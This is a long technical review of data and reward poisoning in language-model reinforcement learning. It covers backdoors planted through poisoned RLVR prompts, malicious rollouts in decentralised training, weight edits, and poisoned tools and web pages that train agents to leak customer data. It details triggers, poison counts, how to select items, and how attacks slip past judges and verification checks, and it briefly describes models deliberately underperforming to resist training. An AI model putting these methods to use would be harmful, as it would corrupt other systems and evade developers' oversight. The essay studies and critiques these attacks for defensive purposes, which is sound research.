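A less destructive fault can remain in a finished product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. The increase seemed harmless at first, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

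The source was a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose. OpenAI compared outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words, and found that this reward tended to favour the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

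The Nerdy instruction worked somewhat like a trigger, but the habit also appeared without it. The reward applied only when the instruction was present, yet during training, goblin mentions without the instruction rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI also found many creature words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It suspects a loop in which the reward made the words more common, developers reused some of the outputs as training examples, and later models learned the habit from those examples. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the habit too.

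In the goblin case, a slight bias in one reward among many passed OpenAI's testing and spread to a later model. But it also spread to ordinary conversations, where users noticed it. Ji and colleagues' reward function explicitly favours safe behaviour when the trigger is absent, while nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a matching penalty for goblins outside the Nerdy personality. An attacker would probably need such a penalty to hide a backdoor. A subtle flaw in code might also have taken longer to find than goblins, which are easy to notice and count.

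### When is reward poisoning possible at all?

The limits described so far come from sampling and the training algorithm, but *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the task itself can also prevent an attack. The paper studies linear Markov decision processes, in which each pair of situation and action has a fixed list of numerical features, and the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of those features. The attacker watches every step, can change any reward, and wants the learner to follow a target policy. The size of the attack is the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards.

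An attack counts as feasible if its cost grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This means that the attacker has to intervene less and less as the learner comes round to the target policy. To test for feasibility, the attacker looks for new reward weights that meet three conditions:

1. In every situation that the target policy reaches, the target action is better than any other action by at least a margin $\epsilon$.
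2. The rewards for the target actions stay the same, so the attack costs nothing once the learner complies.
3. The weights stay within a fixed size limit.

Finding the largest margin $\epsilon$ is a convex optimisation problem. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the attack is feasible if and only if this largest margin is positive. Otherwise, the amount of tampering required grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard algorithm with no special defences.

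Some attacks are impossible even when the attacker can change the rewards. Suppose a learner chooses among three thermostat settings, and its only feature is the heater's power, which is 0 for off, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. It estimates the value of each setting as a weight multiplied by the power. A positive weight makes high the best setting and a negative weight makes off the best, so the attacker cannot make medium the single best choice. If each setting had its own feature, the attacker could make medium the best by lowering the rewards for the other two.

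Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tested the theory on three simulated control tasks, using a neural network to learn approximately linear features for each. For each task, they collected 100 learned versions that the test classified as vulnerable and 100 that it classified as robust. The victim adopted the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable versions, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones. The same task could fall into either group depending on the features the network learned, so a "robust" result does not guarantee that the underlying task is safe.

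The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, because their internal features change during training. It also assumes that the learner explores enough to find the best policy under the rewards it receives. In the thermostat example, the learner never comes to prefer medium, however often it tries it. A language model, by contrast, could probably learn to prefer the attacker's response but may never generate it.

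## Can poisoned prompts implant a backdoor when the rewards are honest?

Poisoned prompts can implant at least one kind of backdoor even when the rewards are honest. Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned problems to the training data of models learning mathematics, science or programming, without changing the verifier or its answer key. After training, the models gave a harmful answer within eight tries to most harmful requests that included the trigger. But the trigger is a long instruction that itself encourages the model to comply, so it may work partly as a jailbreak.

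### Is GRPO safe from poisoned data?

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* calls GRPO "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction", while Guo and colleagues write that rule-based verifiers make RLVR "more vulnerable to attacker manipulation".

Both papers can be right because they assume different attacker access. The first studies flipped preference labels, which a rule-based pipeline doesn't use, while Guo and colleagues' attacker contributes prompts.

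The robustness also comes from the rule, not from GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used a trained reward model, although the labels for that model came from checking answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a pipeline where rules score reasoning problems and reward models score general requests. Its developers trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs, using preferences from another model, DeepSeek-V3, and some prompts from public datasets. They applied the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked teaching the policy to exploit the reward model's flaws. Anyone who could corrupt the preferences could therefore influence such a pipeline, but only briefly. GRPO with a reward model remains common enough that *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) includes it as a baseline.

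The claim of robustness also assumes that one developer runs the training on trusted machines, so it doesn't cover the attack in *Hail to the Thief* (2025), where strangers' machines generate some of the outputs.

An attacker could realistically gain access to training prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025), which introduced an open family of language models, used a variant of GRPO and took many of its prompts from named public datasets. For the reasoning model, these included 3,000 mathematics problems from one collection and 7,129 general prompts from another.

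### How an honest verifier can reinforce harm

Each poisoned item in Guo and colleagues' attack joins a checkable question to a harmful request. A long instruction with worked examples comes first and gives the model the choice to answer both parts or to refuse and stop. The verifier checks only the answer to the checkable question. The model therefore earns 1 if it complies and gets that question right, but 0 if it refuses, because it never answers the question.

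Suppose three of eight responses comply and answer correctly, while five refuse. Each complying response gets an advantage of 1.29 and each refusal gets −0.77. Training therefore reinforces the whole complying response, including the harmful text.

A model could also earn a reward of 1 by answering the question and declining only the harmful request. If one of the five refusals did this, all four correct responses would get an advantage of 1, and training would reinforce the safe one as strongly as the harmful ones. Guo and colleagues describe their attack as rewarding harmful responses and penalising refusals, but the penalty applies only to refusals that also leave the question unanswered. The attack therefore depends on the instruction keeping partial refusals rare.

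An attacker who could change only the observations would achieve much less in an Atari game. TrojDRL's grey square doesn't change the reward for each move, so the attacker had to change rewards as well. A prompt has more influence because it also sets the task. Whoever writes it can affect which behaviours lead to a correct answer, and therefore which ones an honest verifier rewards.

### What 200 poisoned problems did

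Guo and colleagues trained five models with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt and five passes through the data. The clean datasets contained about 8,000 mathematics, 13,000 science and 10,000 programming problems, so the 200 poisoned items added to each made up about 2.4%, 1.5% and 2.0% of the mixtures, respectively. The table shows the reported attack success rates.

| Model | Before training | Clean mathematics data | Poisoned mathematics | Poisoned science | Poisoned code |
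|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 76.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, the trigger degrades safety by an average of 73%, but that figure does not appear in the table. The average attack success rate after poisoning is 69.0%, about 55 percentage points higher than for the untrained models. If safety means the share of requests without a successful attack, it falls from 86% to 31%, a relative drop of 64%.

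A request also counts as a success in these rates if any of eight sampled answers is harmful. A request with a 13% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each try would have a 67% chance of drawing at least one in eight tries. Guo and colleagues also report that a mean score for harmful behaviour rose from 0.05 to 0.35 for Qwen2.5-7B. A single triggered answer is therefore probably much less likely to be harmful than the table suggests, although this may not matter to an attacker who can ask repeatedly.

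Adding clean data did little to weaken the attack. Its average success rate was 67.5% on models trained only on the 200 poisoned items and 69.0% on models also trained on thousands of ordinary problems. When the amount of clean data varied, the success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned items and hardly at all on their share of the data. One likely reason is that few ordinary mathematics problems contain a harmful request, so they give the model little practice at refusing one.

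The attack also worked on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, where the success rate rose from 22.5% to 84.2% after training on mathematics. Longer reasoning did not lower the success rate, which was 83.0% for the shortest reasoning and 87.0% for the longest.

On untriggered prompts, the poisoned models' safety scores were within 0.6 points of those for models trained on clean data. Their accuracy on their training task was also about the same. However, the untriggered safety scores come from different benchmarks than the triggered rates and average all eight answers, while the triggered rates count the worst of eight, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much difference the trigger makes.

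### A behaviour that never appears cannot be reinforced

Suppose each response shows the planted behaviour with probability $p$. The chance that it appears at least once in a group of $G$ responses is

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

With $p = 0.1\%$ and $G = 8$, this is about 0.8%. GRPO also needs some responses in the group to earn a different reward. If the behaviour always earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the chance of a useful group is

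$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this formula to explain why models learn little from very hard questions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the formula is close to $Gp$ when $p$ is small. Doubling a rare behaviour's probability therefore nearly doubles the number of useful groups.

Five passes over 200 poisoned items produce 1,000 groups. If $p$ stayed fixed, the number of useful ones would be:

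| Probability per response | Chance that a group of eight is useful | Expected useful groups in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.008 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 77 |
| 5% | 33.7% | 337 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 992 |

Each useful group raises $p$ a little and makes the next one more likely, so a behaviour that starts at 5% can spread quickly. A behaviour that starts at one in a million will probably never produce a first useful group. Larger groups help, but only gradually. *Knapsack RL* (2025), a paper on dividing a training budget among questions, calculates that a question with a 1% success rate needs 229 responses for a 90% chance of any learning signal.

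A game agent rarely has this difficulty. An Atari agent choosing at random among nine moves has a 61% chance of trying the target move at least once in eight attempts. For a safety-trained language model, the chance can be far smaller. In a related experiment, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, fine-tuned models to underperform deliberately on certain tasks. Reinforcement learning then failed to bring out the models' abilities in biosecurity and AI research because they avoided the successful behaviour. Lai and colleagues found a similar limit when they planted a behaviour before training with GRPO, which made the behaviour common in one model but not in another that had been trained on less poisoned data beforehand.

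Guo and colleagues' attack raises $p$ before training starts. Their instruction works as a mild jailbreak and presents compliance as a matter of chance, so the model complies in some responses and refuses in others. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar technique for legitimate training, adding hints to hard questions so that the model sometimes gets them right.

To choose the poisoned problems, Guo and colleagues sampled several responses to each candidate problem from open Llama 3 models of different sizes and kept the 200 candidates whose results varied most. They counted a response as successful only if it was both harmful and correct on the checkable question. For a pass-or-fail result with success rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$, where a GRPO group is also most likely to be useful. *ThinkPrior* (2026) recommends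 choosing ordinary training problems near the same point, so a developer who filters prompts by difficulty might keep the poisoned ones.

This selection made the attack much more successful. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, the full attack on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 65.2% of the time on average. Without choosing high-variation items, the rate fell to 48.0%. Without checking that responses were both harmful and correct, it fell to 22.6%, slightly below the 23.5% that the same trigger achieved on the original model.

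Exploration may not fully explain that last result. If the original model gave a harmful answer within eight tries for nearly a quarter of triggered requests, some training groups should have included a harmful answer even without selection. But a harmful response earns a reward only if its checkable answer is correct. In unselected items, the reward may have depended more on whether the model could do the mathematics than on whether it complied, in which case training would have reinforced the mathematics.

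An attacker who controls the reward doesn't need to attach a checkable question. *HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to reward harmful answers directly and removed the KL penalty. With only 64 harmful prompts, it made five models give fully harmful answers to 96.01% of test requests on average. The models gave these answers without any trigger, so the attack was not a backdoor.

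*HarmRLVR* also tested the effect of group size. Sampling 16 responses per prompt instead of 4 raised the success rate from 84.0% to 94.1% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 96.9% to 97.0% on Llama 3 8B. Liu and colleagues conclude that stronger safety training requires more exploration to overcome. The starting rates don't fully support this, because Llama 3 gave fully harmful answers less often than Qwen3 before the attack. Unlike Llama 3, Qwen3 also reasons before it answers, and its reasoning often led it to refuse. The reward in these experiments, unlike a verifier that gives only 0 or 1, gave partial credit for partly harmful answers, so a model could move towards the target in steps.

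### A backdoor, or obedience to a jailbreak?

Rando and Tramèr's trigger was an arbitrary word that had no meaning to the model until training gave it one, whereas Guo and colleagues' trigger is an instruction. A model that already obeyed such instructions would comply without any poisoning, so the main control is to test the trigger on a clean model.

Guo and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B and used three automatic judges. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks. The first two judges measure the share of successful requests, and the third gives a harmfulness score.

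| Judge | Original model, no trigger | Original model, trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 14.0 | 23.5 | 65.2 |
| HarmBench | 19.6 | 21.8 | 55.7 |
| StrongREJECT | 14.4 | 10.4 | 37.5 |

The instruction had a modest effect on the original model, and the third judge scored the answers as less harmful with it than without it. Training added 27 to 42 points. Most of the effect therefore comes from training, which supports calling the result a backdoor.

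The control also shows that the paper's main comparison overstates the effect of training. Guo and colleagues define attack success rate on triggered prompts, but their starting figure of 13.9% for Qwen2.5-7B almost exactly matches the untriggered average in this table. When the trigger is present both before and after training, the starting rate is 23.5%, so training added about 42 points, not the 53 that the main results suggest.

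It is less clear whether the model learned to recognise this particular instruction or became more willing to obey any instruction of the same kind. Testing the poisoned model with reworded instructions, and with ordinary jailbreaks that leave out the trigger, would help distinguish these possibilities. Guo and colleagues combined the trigger with three published jailbreak methods, which raised success rates further, but they do not report how those methods performed on the poisoned model without the trigger.

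The same problem affects Guo and colleagues' comparison with SFT. On harmful tasks unlike those in the poisoned data, the attack succeeded 81.9% of the time against a 3B model poisoned through RLVR, compared with 38.9% for one poisoned through SFT with the same number of examples. They credit reinforcement learning with finding and amplifying a wider range of harmful behaviour. But the SFT attack used a single made-up word as its trigger, while the RLVR attack used an instruction to comply. Such an instruction would probably carry over to new tasks more easily than a made-up word under either method.

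The backdoor also gives the attacker less new power than its success rate suggests. A published method that rewrites requests using persuasion techniques succeeded 74.1% of the time on the original Qwen2.5-7B, while the trigger succeeded 65.2% of the time on the poisoned model. The trigger's advantage is that the attacker can reuse one fixed text instead of rewording each request.

A tester is also unlikely to guess an arbitrary word, whereas a long instruction to comply looks more like the jailbreaks that testers already try. A harmful request stands out far more in a mathematics dataset than in a collection of safety comparisons. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger's length makes it easier to detect. Their method is limited to universal jailbreaks, and they consider it impractical for tasks such as classification or sentiment analysis, where SFT backdoors can use a short trigger.

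## What happens when an attacker supplies some of the outputs the model learns from?

An attacker who writes some of the training outputs can teach a model behaviour it would never produce on its own, by putting that behaviour in the outputs. Poisoned prompts and forged rewards work only if the model already produces the behaviour occasionally, because training can reinforce only what appears in the outputs. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen wrote a quarter of the outputs that some small models learned from. After about 40 rounds of training, the models were adding an irrelevant phrase to nearly every answer.

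### Where other people's outputs enter training

In most reinforcement learning for language models, the policy generates its own rollouts. *R²PO* (2026) describes this as a rarely questioned assumption shared by PPO and GRPO. Developers increasingly generate rollouts and update the model on separate machines (*ReFlow*, 2026), so a rollout may come from a slightly older version of the policy. But if the developer runs all the machines, an outsider would have to break into one to change a rollout.

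Outsiders gain action access when they run some of the machines that generate rollouts. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes a network where each participant trains a model and shares its rollouts with the others as plain text. Thousands of volunteers joined a public demonstration. Companies also buy infrastructure for rollout generation from suppliers. According to Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, the company provides it to Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In *ProRL Agent* (2026), a separate server runs an agent's whole task and returns the episode with its reward. Anyone who ran such a server for another developer would have both action and reward access.

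Some developers also add stored outputs from other models. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) puts solutions by DeepSeek-R1 into the same GRPO group as the policy's own attempts. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) does this for agents, but only when every attempt has failed. A stored solution has the most influence when the policy's own attempts fail, because GRPO gives a lone correct answer the largest advantage.

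### One advantage for every token

In the setting that Blagoev and colleagues study, each participant, or node, has a model, the training problems and a program that checks answers. The nodes generate responses, exchange them, score everything they receive and update their own models. A malicious node can only send text to the others and cannot edit their scores or weights.

The attacker takes a correct solution and adds something that the checker ignores. Suppose a group has four responses, one of them from the attacker, and one of the three honest responses is correct:

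| Response | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's phrase, then a correct solution | 1 | +1 |
| Ordinary opening, correct solution | 1 | +1 |
| Ordinary opening, wrong solution | 0 | −1 |
| Ordinary opening, wrong solution | 0 | −1 |

GRPO gives the phrase the same advantage as the mathematics that follows it. The attacker's responses are always correct and honest ones sometimes aren't, so the phrase is correlated with correct answers. Its total advantage is +1, while the total for ordinary openings is −1. Training therefore makes the phrase more likely, even though it didn't help solve the problem.

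The phrase's advantage rises to 1.73 if all three honest responses are wrong, but the model learns nothing from the group if all three are right. The attack should therefore weaken as the honest models improve, and Blagoev and colleagues found that it generally took longer on larger models.

It hardly matters that the policy would never have written the phrase. Before each token, a model gives every possible token a numerical score, which it converts into a probability $\pi$. For a token with advantage $A$, the update pushes that token's score up in proportion to

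$$A\,(1-\pi)$$

A token with a one-in-a-million probability gets almost the full push, while one with a 90% probability gets a tenth of it. Amico and colleagues describe nodes treating shared rollouts as their own "regardless of how unlikely" they are. In their early experiments, the correct answer format spread through the network almost immediately, without a separate reward for formatting. This was a harmless case of the same process, although the format also helped answers earn reward, because the checker had to be able to find them.

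### Four attacks on small models

Blagoev and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, including a coding version for the code attack. One of the four nodes was malicious. Each round had 32 prompts with 12 responses per prompt, and they repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

The experiments covered two ways of dividing the work among nodes. In a horizontal arrangement, all nodes answer the same prompts, so the attacker writes a quarter of the responses to each prompt. In a vertical one, each node chooses its own prompts and writes all the responses to them.

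| Attack | What the malicious node sent | Arrangement | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | Correct solutions with an irrelevant phrase at the start | Horizontal | Phrase in nearly 100% of responses within about 40 rounds |
| False arithmetic | Correct final answers, but with 2 and 2 making 5 in the working | Vertical | About 90% success |
| Unsafe code | Working programs that import the attacker's library | Horizontal | Over 50% success |
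| Overlong answers | The longest correct response out of 80 | Vertical | Length more than doubled |

Some failed attempts at the arithmetic attack still produced wrong sums, but the result wasn't 5. The code attack was the least successful, partly because the library offered only four arithmetic operations, which many programs didn't need. An attacker could keep such a library harmless until developers had deployed the model, then add malicious code to it.

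The malicious node could attack about as successfully without the correct answers by generating several solutions and treating the most common answer as correct. A KL penalty gave little protection at both strengths tested and slowed ordinary learning.

The arrangement made more difference. The horizontal text attack failed when the attacker supplied very few of the responses, while the vertical arithmetic attack hardly weakened. If a share $p$ of a group is poisoned and correct and the rest is wrong, the combined weight of the poisoned responses is

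$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The effect is largest when $p$ is one half, and when $p$ is one fifth it is still 80% of the maximum. An attacker who writes every output in a group can reach the maximum by filling half the group with nonsense, which gets no reward and so raises the advantage of the other half.

These experiments used small models and fairly easy problems. They also made only one update per batch, so PPO-style clipping had no effect. *Reason in the Words You Speak* (2026) reports that clipping suppresses learning from important tokens in another model's reasoning. But even if clipping limited the growth of a token's probability to 20% per batch, the probability could still rise from one in a million to 50% in about 72 batches, so clipping might only delay an attack.

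Some of the attacks were also not well hidden, because the honest models' average reward fell noticeably during the code attack and slightly during the text attack.

### How this differs from changing a game agent's actions

The attack on shared rollouts is closer to Q-Incept's relabelled actions than to TrojDRL's forced ones, because the shared-rollout attack and Q-Incept both credit the target behaviour for a success that something else produced. Q-Incept has to falsify the record to do this, while the shared-rollout attack uses real responses that earn their reward.

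A malicious node can plant an unrelated phrase alongside a correct solution because a text response has room for both. An Atari agent makes one move at a time, so the target move replaces the good one. TrojDRL and Q-Incept also had to change rewards and observations, whereas a malicious node can plant a behaviour that appears all the time without changing either.

### Poisoning without a trigger

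Most of these behaviours are unconditional, so the experiments demonstrate poisoning but not yet a backdoor. The inserted phrase appears regardless of the problem, and Lai and colleagues note that random sampling easily exposes such behaviour. The false arithmetic comes closest to a backdoor, because it appears only when a solution requires adding or multiplying 2 and 2.

A malicious node could try to create a trigger by adding the phrase only when a prompt has some chosen feature. It could pick prompts with that feature in a vertical arrangement, but would have to wait for them in a horizontal one. No published experiment appears to have tested this with shared rollouts. The phrase might well spread to other prompts, as OpenAI's goblins did, since the checker doesn't penalise it on any prompt.

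*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, does use a trigger, but the attacker has a different kind of access. It studies supervised fine-tuning in which each participant holds a few layers of one model. The attacker holds the second of four blocks of layers and never sees the prompts or responses as text. Before the run, the attacker trains a backdoor into a copy of the model, changing only that block, and records how its weights changed. During the run, the attacker adds a tenth of that change to its block every 25 steps, ten times in all.

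With the trigger word in the prompt, the resulting one-billion-parameter model answered 94% of unsafe requests, compared with 20% for a model trained without the attack. It still answered more than 60% after further safety training, whereas the same training removed the backdoor when the attacker had added the whole change at the start. This attacker edits weights directly, so the result doesn't show that shared rollouts could plant the same backdoor. Ersoy and colleagues expect their method to work in reinforcement learning but did not test this.

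### Checking probabilities and asking a judge

Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. The first works when all nodes have the same model. Each node runs the responses it receives through its own copy and checks that every token was among the 50 most likely at that point, since honest nodes sample only from those 50. This stopped the inserted text and the unsafe code but not the false arithmetic, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =".

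The second defence uses a separate language model as a judge to check responses for errors and irrelevant or malicious content. Any response the judge rejects gets zero reward. A 14-billion-parameter judge stopped the text and code attacks completely, but the false arithmetic spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it.

The choice of judge mattered a great deal. The table shows how often different judges accepted poisoned responses and good solutions from the original dataset:

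| Judge | False arithmetic | Inserted text | Good solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, explains its criticism first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 14B, explains its criticism first | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14B, gives only a verdict | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 32B, explains its criticism first | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The judge that caught the most inserted text also rejected a quarter of the good solutions. The largest judge often missed the inserted phrase, perhaps because it mainly evaluated the mathematics. Using the model being trained as its own judge failed because it learned to accept everything. None of the attackers tried to deceive the judge, so these figures may overstate how well judges detect attacks.

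Overlong answers got past both defences. The trained model had written them itself, so every token was plausible, and their reasoning was correct, so the judge accepted them. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to the task. A penalty on length could also help. The globally distributed INTELLECT-2 run subtracted 0.0003 points for each token above or below a requested length, so an answer 2,000 tokens too long lost 0.6 points. Its developers added the penalty to let users control how long the model reasons, and did not test it against an attacker.

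### How working networks verify rollouts

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which untrusted worker machines generate rollouts, and the developer's own machines check them and update the model. A fixed formula assigns prompts to each worker, so the vertical attacker cannot choose them. If a worker's file fails a check, the network rejects the file, then penalises and removes the worker. Workers also report rewards, and the published check tests whether these fall within set bounds. By itself, this check would not catch a false reward within those bounds.

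The main check uses the method in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). Every 32 tokens, the worker records a compact fingerprint of the largest values in the model's last hidden layer. The developer runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the results with the fingerprints. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision tested, with no false alarms.

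The fingerprint shows that the correct model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A worker could write a response by other means, run it through the correct model and record a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a worker could do this with text from a cheaper model. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also check the probabilities of the chosen tokens, because text from a smaller model contains unusually many tokens to which the correct model assigns very low probability. A short phrase inserted into a response of several thousand tokens might not change that pattern enough to notice.

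Workers have exploited this gap on a live network. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a system that pays workers according to how many valid rollouts they produce. Some workers altered the first few tokens of responses to include shortcuts or leak the answer, which is the inserted-text technique used for a different purpose. The trained model's responses then became much shorter, because it no longer had to reason to reach an answer.

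Templar Research responded by checking token probabilities at the start of each response separately from the whole. This check sometimes flags honest work, so the network bans a worker only when a large share of its sampled rollouts fail. An attacker who altered only a few rollouts might stay below that threshold. The trainer also uses rollouts while they are still being checked, so a bad batch can influence about six minutes of training before a ban. Templar Research reports that this did not destabilise training, but that does not rule out a backdoor, since an attacker planting one would want training to look stable.

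Even a perfect check of where each token came from would not stop a worker from generating many genuine responses and sending only the ones it prefers. The overlong-answer attack did this with 80 responses per question. Blagoev and colleagues suggest making generation exactly reproducible from a public random seed, so that others could check the result by repeating it. If the network also assigned the seeds, workers could not choose which responses to send. Without assigned seeds, workers could still amplify what the model already does by selecting responses, but they could not add anything new.

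## Can a poisoned tool or website implant a backdoor during agent training?

A poisoned tool or website can implant something close to a backdoor if a developer records one model using it and trains another model to imitate the recordings. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in a tool's replies and in web pages. Models trained on the resulting recordings later obeyed the same instructions and leaked private data in 92% to 100% of test tasks. Nobody appears to have shown that a hostile environment can do this by itself in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. The Daze attack on robot simulators suggests it might be possible, but a text-based agent does not meet several of that attack's conditions.

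### Who supplies the environments

A language-model agent's environment is the software it acts on, such as a code repository, a spreadsheet program or a copy of a booking site. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, report that the builders include specialist start-ups, older data-labelling firms such as Mercor and Surge, the AI developers' own teams, and companies whose products the environments imitate. Interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000. An exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a shared one, so buyers have a reason to accept environments that their competitors also use. One tampered environment could therefore reach several developers.

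Some suppliers are very small. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) profiles a San Francisco start-up that simulates financial work. Its chief executive told Fortune that four of the top five American AI labs with closed models are paying customers. Shao also reports that nearly half of Scale AI's new data-training projects involve reinforcement learning environments.

Anyone can publish an environment on the public hub run by Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2. Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026) reports that by February, more than 250 creators had published over 1,000 environments there, and users had downloaded them more than 100,000 times. The hub is also a registry of Python packages, according to the company's documentation, so a developer who uses one of these environments runs its author's code. The company's *Releasing Lab* reports that customers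 had run more than 10,000 training jobs on its platform by May, but does not give the number that used a stranger's environment.

Other environments run on someone else's server. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) describes a shared standard that connects environments to training software over ordinary web protocols and the Model Context Protocol. Developers have the least control when they send an agent to browse live websites, because they may have no contract with the owners and no say in what the pages contain.

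These suppliers have different kinds of access. A package on Prime Intellect's hub contains the tasks, the tools and the scoring rules, so its author has observation, environment and reward access. The operator of a website or tool server has only environment access, and only while the agent is using that site or tool.

The risk also depends on how the developer uses the environment. Barber and Denain found that developers mainly use environments for reinforcement learning, but also save successful episodes for supervised fine-tuning. One founder said that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Another founder could not tell which method customers were using. So suppliers may not know whether a model will learn from its own attempts in their environment or from recordings of another model's attempts.

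### Poisoned recordings

In work presented at the ACM CAIS conference in May 2026, Boisvert and colleagues compared an attacker who supplies recordings, one who supplies a base model, and one who controls only a tool or web page.

The experiments used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline, talking to a simulated customer and using tools to look up and change orders. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. In the main planted behaviour, the agent sent the customer's details or the user's goal to the attacker's server, then carried on with the task.

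To test an attacker who supplies recordings, Boisvert and colleagues added poisoned conversations to about 4,000 successful customer-service conversations. In the poisoned ones, a tool's reply included a bland privacy notice, and the agent leaked the customer's data in its next step. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with 200 poisoned conversations, or 5%, leaked data 99.7% of the time when the notice appeared.

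The effect appeared suddenly as the number of poisoned conversations grew. Forty had no effect and 80 produced leaks in 1.0% of tasks, but 100 produced leaks in 97.1%. In the web dataset, each step is a separate example, so its numbers are not directly comparable. The smallest number of poisoned steps that had any effect was 225, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%.

This jump might occur at a higher or lower number of poisoned conversations in a second training run. The margins of error in the customer-service results are about what chance would produce over 345 test attempts (115 tasks, three times each), so they do not cover differences between training runs.

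The number also depends on the model and the trigger. The same 200 conversations gave a success rate of 99.7% in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but 47.0% in one with 3 billion. On web tasks with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger written in ordinary prose worked 98.2% of the time, while a meaningless string of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. With 25% of the data poisoned, the meaningless string worked 59.0% of the time, but the agent did worse on its normal tasks.

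In Boisvert and colleagues' tests, the 7B model completed 41.7% of the shop's tasks after clean training and 35.4% after training with 5% poisoned data. They write that poisoned models completed as many tasks as clean ones, and this difference could be due to chance. Even if the drop is real, a developer might miss it, because the model completed only 22.6% before any training and the poisoned version would look like a clear improvement.

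The 7B model learned the backdoor from retail conversations, but it also leaked data in 82.1% of airline tasks. The 3B model leaked data in only 1.0% of them.

A data leak is easy to hide because the agent can still finish its work. When Boisvert and colleagues instead trained a web agent to go to the attacker's site, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

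### Further training on clean data

Further training may not remove a backdoor from a base model that a developer downloads. Boisvert and colleagues tested this by training heavily poisoned models on clean examples. The models' original training data was 50% poisoned for customer service and 25% for the web. The attack still worked more than 90% of the time in customer service after as many as 5,000 clean examples, and 100% of the time on the web.

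The customer-service test was fairly gentle. Only 70 of the clean examples came from airline conversations, and the rest were general tool-use examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, was a tenth of the rate used to plant the backdoor. The web test is more convincing because its clean data came from the collection the attacker had poisoned, with the poisoned examples removed.

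In the same experiments, a defence that checks a model's weights for unusual changes flagged every attack. It also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and every harmless web task, so it was useless in practice.

Boisvert and colleagues also ran GRPO on a customer-service model with a backdoor. Its starting scores match those of the model trained on 5% poisoned conversations, so this experiment did not test a model poisoned through a tool. Training used 200 clean tasks and rewarded the model only for completing them. After three passes, task success had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success rate had gone from 99.7% to 99.6%.

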